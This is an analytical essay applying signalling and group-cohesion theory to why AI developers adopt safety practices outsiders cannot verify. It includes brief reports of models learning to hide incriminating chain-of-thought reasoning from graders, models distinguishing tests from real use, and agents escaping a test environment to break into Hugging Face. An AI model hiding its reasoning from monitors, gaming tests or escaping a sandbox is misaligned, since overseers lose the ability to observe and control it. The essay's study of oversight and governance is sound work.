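# Why AI developers adopt costly safety practices that outsiders can hardly verify

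## The practices, their costs and who can see them

AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They spend money, staff time and computing power on safety practices. They test models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, monitor how they behave in use, and sometimes hold a product back. Most of this work happens inside the company. Insiders, meaning a developer's staff and leaders, can see some of it. Outsiders, including customers, investors, rivals, regulators and the public, have no access to the internal records and can seldom confirm that a company has done what it announced.

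Developers report spending a good deal on these practices, which is hard to explain if outsiders cannot tell a company that carries out a practice from one that only claims to. A company could announce the practice, collect whatever credit comes with it, and save the expense. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use when they run. Outsiders cannot turn that percentage into a total because, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company did not say what share of its computing power it monitors.

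### From training to release

A model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one in stages. In pre-training, they run huge amounts of text, images or audio through the network, and the training software adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. According to a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, a thief who copied the weights would have the model and could perhaps undo its training to refuse dangerous requests.

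Post-training turns the raw network into a model people can use. In reinforcement learning, one of its main techniques, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a program that checks whether an answer is correct, or another language model.

Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train models to do this because it improves results on hard problems, but staff or monitoring software can also read the chain of thought for signs that a model is cheating or attempting something nobody asked for. If a grader reads it too and gives low scores to incriminating passages, the model may learn to leave those passages out without changing its behaviour. Developers who want the chain of thought to remain informative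 therefore try to keep it away from the graders.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of November 2026, divides a model's path to the public into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company keeps the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should prevent it from reaching other systems. During internal deployment, the company's own staff use the model. This stage matters because leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they sell, but outsiders see little of it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff used an unreleased model that could work on long tasks, and how it failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

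Before releasing a model externally, developers run evaluations, which test what it can do, and red-teaming exercises, in which people or programs attack it to find weaknesses. They commonly publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model. A clean result is weak evidence of safety. Bengio and colleagues point out that red teams often miss faults, especially when they have little access or time, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

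### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Developers began publishing them in 2023, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act on their own. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks and lists recurring features, such as conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests, and internal and external oversight.

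Much of a framework consists of if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment primer gives their general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and it will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. The tripwire in the primer's example is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Once a model has this ability, the developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. If the developer can meet neither condition, it should not deploy or keep the model.

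Finding out whether a model has reached the tripwire also costs money. In the ideal experiment, novices would try to make and release a weapon with the model's help and be compared with a group working without it, but nobody can responsibly run that experiment. Laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute are the closest alternative, but they are expensive and slow. As of 2024, most evaluators used quick tests that were easier than the real task, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these tests is probably far from the tripwire, but a good score doesn't show whether the model has reached it. Two companies can therefore both promise to "evaluate" a model and spend very different amounts on the evaluation.

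The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI judged that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have cyber capabilities at the Critical level, and began to require monitoring whenever Astra ran with tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation on 1 September, the company's first at Critical.

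An if-then commitment places little burden on a company until a model nears the threshold, which may happen years later or never. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes this as a strength, because people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who doubt they will ever arrive can agree on the same text. It is a drawback for anyone trying to judge the company, because developers can sign easily whether or not they are serious about safety, and they may look alike until the condition is met.

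Publication is also no longer wholly voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets disclosure requirements for frameworks, and the EU has a code of practice to help developers comply with its AI Act. OpenAI now publishes a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for these duties and keeps the practices that go beyond the law in its *Preparedness Framework*.

### Announcement, performance and effect

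People use the phrase "safety practice" for three things that do not always occur together. The announcement is a company's public statement that it does something or will do it. The performance is the company actually doing it. The effect is the resulting change, if any, in the risk of harm.

Announcements differ in how much they claim. In September 2026 OpenAI promised to slow or stop the development or deployment of systems that it could not sufficiently safeguard. The same month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and called full safety cases (evidence-based arguments of the kind used in aviation) an aspiration. Anyone can read both statements, but carrying out the practices may leave no public trace, and even the company may not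 know what effect they have. Bengio and colleagues judge that there is limited evidence on how well such practices work in the real world, and note that there are no standardised external audits of whether companies comply with their frameworks.

A developer can break its own safety policy without noticing. OpenAI, for example, had a policy against letting graders read models' chains of thought. When it later built software to look for breaches, it found that graders had read them in some training runs for several released models. OpenAI concluded that the lapse was unlikely to have made the models' reasoning much less useful for monitoring.

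Redwood Research, an outside group that studies AI safety, saw a draft of that analysis and published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis and estimated that its evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry that the lapse would otherwise have caused him about deploying the models. But he also described damage that the evidence could not rule out. If a model had mentioned power-seeking aims in one in a thousand of the affected attempts and the grader had marked it down each time, the model could have learned to stop mentioning them without changing OpenAI's overall score for monitorability. OpenAI staff told him they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons, and the company left the scale of its reinforcement learning out of the post as commercially sensitive. He wrote that the post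 was "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who assumed that OpenAI reported selectively.

Anthropic made a similar mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the scoring process, and that Anthropic trained three models without noticing. A gap between what a developer announces and what it does is therefore not proof of bad faith, and insiders cannot always see the gap either.

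### Eight practices compared

The costs include salaries, chips and outside experts, as well as opportunities that a company gives up. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers who delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious rivals. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and it wrote that stricter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Its leaders later acknowledged that a further pause in September came at a competitive cost, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Outsiders learn about these costs, as they do about the practices, largely from the company's own statements.

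| Practice | What it costs | Who pays | What outsiders can see | What insiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Staff time; less freedom later; embarrassment or legal trouble after a breach | The company and the leaders who must answer for it | The full text and every public revision | Whether managers follow it when it is inconvenient |
| Testing before release | Experts, computing power and calendar time | The company; product teams that wait for results | The results that the company prints in a system card | How hard the testers tried, and what leaders did with the findings |
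| Delaying a release | Sales, and part of a lead over rivals | Shareholders, including staff with shares; customers who wait | A missed or postponed date, but seldom the true reason | The reason, for those close to the decision |
| Reserving computing power for safety research | Chips that could have trained or run products | Other research and product teams | The pledge and any published research, but rarely the amounts | Whether safety teams get the chips they ask for |
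| Keeping graders from seeing the chain of thought | A possible source of training feedback; software to catch errors | Training teams | The stated rule, and breaches that the company discloses | The training set-up, although errors can escape staff too |
| Protecting model weights | Security staff and equipment; slower research | The company; researchers who work under access limits | General descriptions, and a theft if someone reports it | Daily restrictions; the whole picture only for security staff |
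| Monitoring internal use | Computing power (OpenAI estimates 20% on top of what it monitors); people on call | The company; staff whose work an alert interrupts | A description of the system, and incidents that the company reports | Alerts, interruptions and withdrawn access |
| Refusing a contract | Revenue, and perhaps the customer's goodwill | Shareholders; sales teams | The refusal, if either side makes it public | The terms and the internal argument, for those involved |

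Outsiders see least of the practices that consist of continuous work, such as monitoring or protecting model weights. They can more easily observe a delay or a refusal, but the motive is no easier to see. If a product is late for technical reasons, the company can claim that it held the product back for safety.

Insiders often learn of the disruption a safety practice causes because it affects their own work. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then reviewed its research workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume, and a significant number were still waiting in mid-August. A researcher whose experiment had stopped could tell that new rules were in force without reading a company post. But the same researcher may know nothing about how the company negotiates contracts or who can access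 the model weights, so insiders can differ widely in what they know about the same firm.

Outsiders may also form a view of a company's internal culture that the company rejects. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleged a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI's agreements with the four firms give these outside evaluators access to its internal models and records, so their staff are somewhere between insiders and outsiders.

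### Two explanations

One explanation treats costly safety practices as signals to outsiders. A careful developer would like customers, investors and regulators to recognise it as careful, but statements alone will not persuade them, because a careless developer can issue the same statements. An act that a careless developer would find too expensive to copy could persuade them. Companies' own documents offer some support for this explanation. OpenAI lists "build trust" among the aims of its *Preparedness Framework* and writes of building confidence that it is meeting its commitments. But an act can persuade only people who see it or some consequence of it, and for half the practices in the table outsiders see little beyond the company's description.

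The other explanation is that the practices strengthen social ties within the company. A company that gives up chips, time or revenue for safety shows its own people that it means what it says, which may make them more willing to join, stay, work hard, and trust the leadership and one another. Scholars of religious and other close communities have made similar arguments about sacrifice. On this view, it matters much less that outsiders cannot verify the practices, because the people they are meant to convince work at the company and share in the sacrifice. Those people still need to see enough of the practices themselves, since a safeguard known only to a small security team can do little to strengthen other employees' ties to the company.

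The two explanations involve different audiences, and both can be true of the same act. Postponing a release may reassure a regulator and also persuade an engineer to turn down a rival's job offer. The company may also be acting out of legal duty or fear of an accident. Both explanations concern why a company adopts a practice, not whether the practice makes a model safer. A developer might test a model only to impress regulators and still catch a real danger, while a safeguard that the whole staff believes in might have no effect.

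## How a costly practice can convince outsiders

A careful developer that wants outsiders to recognise its care is in much the same position as a capable job applicant. An employer cannot tell in advance how well an applicant will work, and good and bad applicants alike will say they are hard-working. Spence (1973) worked out in *Job Market Signaling* when education could help an employer tell the good applicants from the bad, and later work on costly signals built on his model.

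Spence uses the word "signal" for characteristics that an employer can observe and that the applicant can change at some cost in money, time or effort, such as education. He calls characteristics that the applicant can't change, such as age, "indices". Applicants can signal without trying to send a message, as when someone studies only because graduates earn more. Similarly, a developer that tests its models because it fears an accident may inform outsiders without meaning to.

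### Two groups and one employer

Spence's example has two groups of applicants. A member of Group I is worth 1 to the employer, and a member of Group II is worth 2. Anyone can acquire an amount of education, y, which doesn't make them more productive. Acquiring y costs a member of Group I y and a member of Group II y/2.

The employer starts out believing that everyone with at least k units of education belongs to Group II and everyone else to Group I, so it pays 2 to people with at least k units and 1 to the rest. Education short of k doesn't raise the wage, and neither does education beyond k, so each applicant chooses either none or exactly k. Without education, an applicant from either group nets 1. With k units, a member of Group I nets 2 − k and a member of Group II nets 2 − k/2. Members of Group I therefore choose no education if k is more than 1, and members of Group II choose k units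 if k is less than 2.

So for any k between 1 and 2, Group II studies and Group I does not. If k is 1.5, studying costs a member of Group II 0.75 and would cost a member of Group I 1.5, for the same wage rise of 1. The employer finds that the people it hires are as productive as it expected, so it has no reason to change its belief. Economists call this outcome separating because an observer can tell the groups apart by their behavior.

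Education separates the two groups only because it costs them different amounts. If it cost both groups y, no value of k would separate them, because everyone would study if k were below 1 and nobody would if it were above 1. A larger cost does not make the signal better. The employer identifies the groups just as well when k is 1.1 as when it is 1.9, so the extra education is wasted. If the groups are equally large, both would be better off if nobody signalled and everyone earned the average wage of 1.5, but a member of Group II who gave up education while the others kept it would not gain.

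A difference in cost is necessary, but it may not be enough. Spence imagines a case where education comes only in amounts of one unit or three. Three units cost a member of Group II more than the wage rise is worth, and one unit is too little to set them apart from Group I. Developers may have a similar problem if they can show the public only a policy document, which anyone can write, or the cancellation of a major product, which even a careful company may be unable to afford. Education can also stop working as a signal if it is so productive that everyone invests heavily in it. Protecting model weights may be like this, since even a developer with no interest in public safety has a commercial reason to prevent their theft.

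The same model can produce pooling, in which different kinds of people behave alike and an observer learns nothing. Suppose the two groups are equally large. The employer pays 1 to anyone with education below k, whom it assumes to be in Group I, and 1.5 to anyone at or above k, whom it treats as a random draw from both groups. If k is below 0.5, every applicant studies up to k, because the extra wage exceeds the cost of studying. This can happen even if education costs both groups the same.

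Safety frameworks could end up in this position. If customers and regulators treat a developer without a framework as careless, every developer will publish one, and publication will no longer show which of them are careful. In another pooling outcome, nobody studies because the employer demands too much education. The employer may be wrong about highly educated applicants, but it never meets one to find out.

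### Honest signals need not be wasteful

Biologists have a similar puzzle about animals. An impressive tail may help a peacock attract a mate, but what stops a sickly peacock from growing one too? In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, that such displays are reliable because they reduce the animal's chance of survival. He later clarified that the displays also had to be wasteful. In 1990 Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in which males choose how much to invest in a display, and a given increase harms a low-quality male more than a high-quality one. Grafen thought the model vindicated Zahavi. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* quotes his conclusion that if a trait signals quality, "then it must be a handicap".

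Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that each male in Grafen's model invests as much in his display as is worthwhile given his condition, rather than wasting resources to prove that he can. The displays are honest because the best level of investment is higher for a stronger male. Penn and Számadó also point out that signals can stay honest without honest senders wasting anything, either because different senders gain different amounts from signalling or because other animals punish cheats.

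*Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) took the criticism further with a general mathematical model. In the model, whether honest signalling is stable depends on what a sender would lose by exaggerating, not on the cost an honest sender incurs. That cost can be zero, or even negative, so that the sender would benefit from the signal whatever the receiver did. The result is theoretical, and the paper offers predictions for others to test on real animals.

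How much a developer spends on safety is a poor guide to its sincerity. OpenAI's 20% estimate for monitoring would mean more to an outsider who also knew what the same monitoring would cost a careless company. If a careless company would pay the same and gain the same, the figure doesn't help outsiders distinguish careful companies from careless ones. A practice that costs little can be more informative. A company whose researchers already want to study how models fail may find it easy to publish good work on the subject, while a company that has driven such researchers away would find it very hard.

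### Tying hands and sinking costs

Governments also need to convince sceptical outsiders. A state that threatens war over territory has reason to exaggerate its resolve, and its opponent knows this. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways a leader could make the threat credible. The first is tying hands, where the leader makes a public commitment and voters or other domestic audiences will punish the leader for backing down. The second is sinking costs, where the leader immediately spends money, for instance on mobilising troops, that cannot be recovered whatever happens.

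In Fearon's model, leaders who use either method never bluff. They do better on average by tying hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that the absence of bluffing is puzzling, because the logic that rules it out does not always seem to work in practice. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, modelled mobilisation as combining both methods, because a state pays for its troops whether or not it fights, and the troops make it more likely to win if it does. Bluffing is possible in his model.

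A safety framework is mostly an attempt to do what Fearon calls tying hands. It is easy to publish, and the company suffers later if it breaks its word and the audience reacts. In Fearon's case, the domestic audience can see whether a leader who threatened war has backed down, but a developer's audience may not know whether the company ran the tests or switched on the monitoring. The framework therefore binds the company only if someone finds out when it breaks its word.

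Tying hands also differs from signalling in the narrow sense. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying this distinction. A signal reveals what the sender already wants, while a commitment changes the sender's later incentives. An enforceable promise could therefore improve the conduct of a developer that cares nothing for safety, and outsiders would not need to know whether the developer cared.

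### Four kinds of cost

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two methods differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether its size depends on what the sender does afterwards. Combining these distinctions gives four possibilities, so Quek added installment costs and reducible costs. In October 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in the report *Decoding Intentions*, which is the source of the examples in the last column.

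| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Whether later conduct changes the cost | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk cost | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment cost | Later, often over a long period | No, provided that the sender keeps paying | Continuing verification of AI systems; tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
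| Reducible cost | At once | Yes: the sender can offset some of the cost by following through | Investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret |

Quek's example of a reducible cost is a government evacuating civilians from a border during a crisis. The evacuation is expensive, but it would reduce the losses in a war, which makes the government's threat to fight more believable. Similarly, a developer that has already built the safeguards its framework will require has made its promise easier to keep.

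Everyday practices such as monitoring have installment costs, which, unlike sunk costs, the sender may stop paying. Quek concludes that a promise of future installments may need support from something that ties the sender's hands. A company that announces permanent monitoring has shown only that it intends to pay for it. Outsiders must either trust that intention or have some way to notice if the company stops paying.

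CSET's report defines costly signals as statements or actions that will leave the sender worse off if it fails to follow through on them. That definition fits tied hands better than sunk costs, which the sender bears even if it keeps its word. Spending money on a testing facility can still be informative, but only if a careful developer expects to gain more from the facility than a careless one would. The report also warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional.

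Quek tested the four kinds in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war over a territory, and that its threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. For sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs, a small cost was no more convincing than none, but a large one was. Reducible costs made the threat more credible even when they were small. However, the countries were imaginary and the experimenter told participants the cost, whereas someone assessing a real developer would first have to find out whether it had incurred any.

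### What counts as a signal from a developer

Rosenstock (2023) applies this theory to AI companies in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*. "Beneficence signalling" covers all the ways developers can convey to one another, users, regulators and the public that their technology and methods are good for society. The paper is conceptual and contains no data on particular companies. Its main addition to the models above is an account of how signals gain and lose meaning.

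Anything visible that a developer does can become a signal, whether or not the company chose it. The people who write a company's ethical principles may sincerely intend to follow them, but the document doesn't help predict what the company will do if commercial pressure will override those principles. Rosenstock therefore advises outsiders to look for signals that are hard to fake instead of trying to detect intentions, which nobody can observe.

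A Thomson's gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows agility that a slow gazelle lacks. Poisonous frogs advertise themselves with bright colours, but some harmless frogs have the same colours. Rosenstock treats "costly" and "hard to fake" as two ways of describing the same incentive, since a signal is hard to fake when it would be very costly for the wrong kind of sender. By this standard, a pledge to take testing seriously is closer to the frogs' colours, while a detailed study of how a company's safeguards failed is closer to the gazelle's leap, because someone must have tested the safeguards to write it.

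Rosenstock argues that deception can survive if it is rare or slight, because people then still believe signals that senders can fake. A shopper who buys a bag of rice labelled 5 kg and finds 2 kg inside will blame the shop and go on believing other labels. If most labels were false, shoppers would ignore them. Small deceptions last longer than large ones, especially when the wording is as vague as a promise to "evaluate" a model. Developers nearly always know more about their models than the people judging them, and may mislead with true statements, for instance by publishing a good score and leaving out a related bad one.

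Rewarding a signal can also make it less informative. If customers favour models with high scores on a safety test, companies will try to raise their scores, which may go up without any improvement in safety. Rosenstock compares this with student essays, which stopped being good evidence of learning after the release of ChatGPT. A teacher can police students, redesign the assignment so that doing it well still requires learning, or try to make students care more about learning than about marks. Rosenstock thinks the equivalent of redesigning the assignment is the best prospect for companies, with outsiders' demands designed so that the profitable response is also the socially useful one. Policing alone leads companies to look for loopholes, and outsiders cannot directly change a company's values.

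### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer gains 100 if outsiders believe it carries out a certain safety practice. The gain might come from extra customers, cheaper investment or lighter regulation. The practice costs a committed developer 60, after subtracting the value it places on direct benefits such as a lower risk of accidents. An uncommitted developer values those benefits less, so its net cost is 130.

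If outsiders can watch the practice, the committed developer performs it and gains 40 overall, while the uncommitted developer doesn't because it would lose 30. Outsiders can therefore tell the two apart, as the employer in Spence's model can with workers.

Now suppose outsiders can see only the claim. A developer can announce the practice and skip it, which costs 5. Outsiders catch the deception with probability q, and the developer then loses the 100 and a further 50 through fines, cancelled contracts or embarrassment. On average, faking yields 100(1 − q) − 50q − 5 = 95 − 150q.

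An uncommitted developer gets 0 if it makes no claim, so it does better by faking when q is below about 0.63. A committed developer would get 40 from performing the practice honestly, so it also does better by faking if q is below about 0.37.

| Chance that outsiders catch a false claim | Committed developer | Uncommitted developer | What outsiders learn from a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.37 | Claims without performing | Claims without performing | Nothing |
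| Between 0.37 and 0.63 | Claims and performs | Claims without performing | Nothing, until they catch someone |
| Above 0.63 | Claims and performs | Makes no claim | That the developer is committed |

Between 0.37 and 0.63, the two developers behave the same in public even though they behave differently internally. The committed one still pays 60 for the practice, but this doesn't help outsiders tell it apart from the other.

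A heavier penalty can make up for weak detection. If the penalty for being caught were 850 instead of 50, a one-in-ten chance of detection would be enough to deter the uncommitted developer. No penalty will work, though, if q is zero. Heavy penalties also endanger honest companies that make mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic both accidentally exposed chains of thought to graders, and an outsider might not distinguish such a lapse from a false promise. A committed developer mistaken for a fraud would lose 950, counting both the lost reward and the penalty, so it would be better off making no claim if the chance of that mistake were more than about 4%.

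So far the reward has stayed at 100 however many developers were faking. Real observers would discount claims they suspect are false. Suppose half of all developers are committed, and outsiders scale the reward to the share of claims they expect to be genuine. If every developer claimed to follow the practice but only the committed half did, a claim would be worth 50. That is less than the 60 a committed developer spends on the practice, so committed developers would give it up.

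When q, the chance of detection, is 0.6, there is a stable outcome in which about one in seven uncommitted developers fakes. Seven in eight claims are then genuine and a claim is worth 87.5, so an uncommitted developer gains nothing on average by faking. A committed developer earns 27.5 instead of 40 because other companies fake. If q is below 0.5, no such outcome exists. Even the committed developer abandons the practice, and outsiders learn to ignore claims. Scepticism keeps outsiders from rewarding fakes, but here it also raises the minimum chance of detection at which anyone will perform the practice from 0.37 to 0.5.

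### When outsiders cannot see the cost

Outsiders cannot learn anything from a cost they do not see. Spence made observability part of his definition of a signal, and the participants in Quek's experiments knew the cost because the experimenter had stated it. Outsiders usually have only the developer's word about internal monitoring or restricted access to model weights, and giving that word is the part that costs 5 in the example. Signalling can explain such practices only if some information about them gets out, or if the company expects it to.

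Outsiders might learn from leaks whether a company is carrying out the practice, since staff talk to friends and reporters, and some leave for rival companies. In the example, q includes the possibility of leaks. However, leaks are more likely to concern failures than routine good conduct, because an employee who finds the monitoring switched off has something to report. Outsiders must therefore draw their conclusions from the absence of leaks, which is stronger evidence the more likely a failure was to come out. Suppose that half of the companies making a claim are faking. If each fake has a 50% chance of coming to light, an outsider who has heard nothing can put the probability that a given claim is genuine at about 67%. If only one fake in ten comes to light, the probability is 53%, barely above the initial 50%.

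A company can also disclose a cost later. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that holding back its chatbot Claude lost the company the lead in consumer AI. A later account can influence people only after they hear it, and it comes from the company that benefits from it. Disclosure at the time is more useful. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from general release. Outsiders could see then that the public could not use the model, but not how much revenue Anthropic had given up.

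Expecting later disclosure might be enough to make a developer behave well now, but only if the developer believes that unflattering facts will be disclosed too and cares about its reputation at that point. A company that can choose which records to release has little to fear from disclosure, and one that needs to raise money this year may not be influenced much by what people will learn in five years.

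Reputation is a more promising reply, because it lets outsiders learn from a company's whole history. Spence deliberately left reputation out of his model because his job applicants enter the market too rarely to build one, and he noted that markets with frequent sellers may work quite differently. AI developers release models several times a year and deal repeatedly with the same customers and officials. Rosenstock cites earlier modelling work in which players could apologise after letting a partner down. Cooperation could evolve even though some apologies were false, provided that the same players dealt with each other often enough and some were willing to risk accepting an apology at the start.

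Repetition helps only if each round leaves some evidence of what the company did. A customer soon finds out whether a model writes good software, but safety practices exist largely to prevent rare events, so a careless company may go years without an accident. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of a visible accident each year and a careless one has a 2% chance. An outsider who initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be either, and then sees five years without an accident, should raise the probability that it is careful from 50% to about 51%. An accident would be more informative, lowering the probability to about a third, but that evidence would come only after the harm had happened.

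Outsiders may judge the practices they cannot see by the ones they can. If a company publicly turns down a profitable contract, outsiders may infer that it also protects its model weights. This is reasonable if the same concern for safety drives both decisions. But a company that knows this can spend heavily on visible practices and skimp on security and monitoring.

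## How a costly practice can unite the people inside

A company that spends on visible safety practices and skimps on hidden ones will find it harder to mislead its staff than outsiders, because some staff run the monitoring or guard the model weights. Social scientists have proposed several ways a costly practice could tie members more closely to their group. Demanding rules may put off people who would contribute little (screening). Leaders who make sacrifices may convince followers that they believe what they say (persuasion). People who make a sacrifice themselves may come to value the group more (attachment). Most of the evidence comes from religious groups, laboratory games and ordinary employers, so it applies to AI developers only by analogy.

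### Screening: strict rules and free riders

In *Sacrifice and Stigma*, Iannaccone (1992) set out to explain why religious groups with strange requirements and apparently wasteful prohibitions keep succeeding. Econlib's *Religious Fundamentalism and the Art of Motorcycle Club Maintenance* gives the burnt offerings in Leviticus as an example of sacrifice and the shaved heads of the Hare Krishnas as an example of stigma.

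Iannaccone treats religion as a club good, which members produce and enjoy together. A service is more rewarding when the rest of the congregation turns up and joins in. Each member therefore has an incentive to free ride, enjoying what the others contribute while contributing little. A church cannot easily measure how much effort people put in, and it is reluctant to expel anyone while trying to win converts.

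A group can demand something visible from its members, such as unusual clothing or abstinence from alcohol. People who want the benefits without the work stay away, because the demand is a greater burden than a half-hearted membership is worth. Those who join put more of their time into the group, because life outside it becomes less attractive when outsiders may avoid someone who looks odd. *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (2008) quotes Iannaccone's later summary that potential members must "participate fully or not at all". The sacrifice need not produce anything useful. Iannaccone meant the argument to cover non-religious groups too, including communes, political parties and work groups.

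Real churches are a poor place to test this, since people may join a strict one simply because they like strictness. Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues therefore looked for the same effects in an anonymous laboratory game with no doctrine or group identity (*Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs*, 2013).

In the ordinary version of the game, four players receive ten tokens each. A player earns 1 experimental dollar for each token kept. Each token given to the group earns all four players 0.40 each, or 1.60 in total, so the giver is 0.60 worse off but the group is better off. Each player earns 16 if everyone gives everything and 10 if nobody gives anything, and players who care only about their own earnings will give nothing.

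In the second version, players first choose a lower return on the tokens they keep, between 0.55 and 0.95. The experimenters group players with similar choices and apply each group's average choice to all its members. Nobody receives the money that players give up this way. A purely selfish player would still contribute nothing and choose 0.95, the smallest sacrifice. But some people get satisfaction from cooperating, and the lower return makes cooperation cheaper. At a return of 0.55, giving a token away costs the giver only 0.15 instead of 0.60.

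Players who chose larger sacrifices contributed more to their groups, and free riders mostly chose other groups. Aimone and colleagues attribute the higher contributions both to who joined and to the lower price of giving. Members of high-sacrifice groups could expect to gain on average, but they also ran a greater risk of losing, because in a group with a return of 0.55, members had to give more than about 4.3 tokens each to earn as much as players in the ordinary game who gave nothing.

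At an AI developer, the equivalent of a strict rule would be a requirement that bothers indifferent employees more than it bothers committed ones, such as slow approval for experiments or limits on who can handle model weights. Such rules could also drive away capable people who would have become committed after a year or two in the job.

### Persuasion: leaders who act on their beliefs

Screening selects people who are already committed. *The Evolution of Costly Displays, Cooperation and Religion* (Henrich, 2009) is about how people become committed in the first place. Humans learn most of what they know from others, which makes them vulnerable to speakers who profit from spreading beliefs they do not hold. Learners can protect themselves by watching what the speaker does. For example, someone who says a mushroom is safe is more convincing after eating one.

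Henrich calls such conduct a credibility-enhancing display, an action that would be costly to someone who did not hold the belief they profess. A person who eats the mushroom risks little in their own eyes if they are sure it is harmless, but a great deal if they suspect it is poisonous. Henrich applies the idea to firewalking, ritual scarring and animal sacrifice, which researchers had long associated with deep commitment to a group. In his mathematical model, a belief and a costly practice can sustain each other, because the practice makes the belief persuasive and the belief makes people willing to do it.

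If the head of a developer tells staff that the next model could be dangerous and then delays it at great expense, staff who doubted the danger may begin to take it seriously. However, the delay is evidence only that the leader is sincere, and a sincere leader can be wrong. Sceptical employees also have reason to find the delay less convincing if investors bear the expense, because spending their money is a much smaller sacrifice for a chief executive than giving up personal wealth or control of the company.

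### Attachment: valuing what one has paid for

In a classic 1959 experiment on attachment, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills invited college women to join a discussion group about sex. Some first had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to the experimenter, others read milder material, and the rest read nothing. All of them then listened to a recording of the group, which the researchers had made as dull as they could. The women who went through the severe initiation rated the discussion and its participants more highly than the others did.

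Aronson and Mills explained this as effort justification. People dislike thinking that they suffered for something worthless, so they persuade themselves that it was worthwhile. In 1966 Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson obtained a similar result with electric shocks. Stronger shocks made people like a dull group more when they had to take the shocks to join it, but not when the shocks were part of a separate experiment.

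Evidence from real groups is less encouraging. In 2022 Aldo Cimino and Benjamin Thomas followed successive sets of recruits through an American fraternity's months-long induction and found little sign that harsher hazing made them feel more solidarity. A laboratory initiation lasts minutes and leads to a group the participant has never met, whereas fraternity recruits get to know the members, which may matter far more to them than the hazing.

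Effort justification applies to hardships that people accept voluntarily and bear themselves. A researcher who chose to join a developer with strict security, and who puts up with it every day, might come to value the place more. Effort justification gives no reason to expect the same of a colleague who only reads that the company spent a large sum on monitoring. Staff who had no say in a new restriction might resent it.

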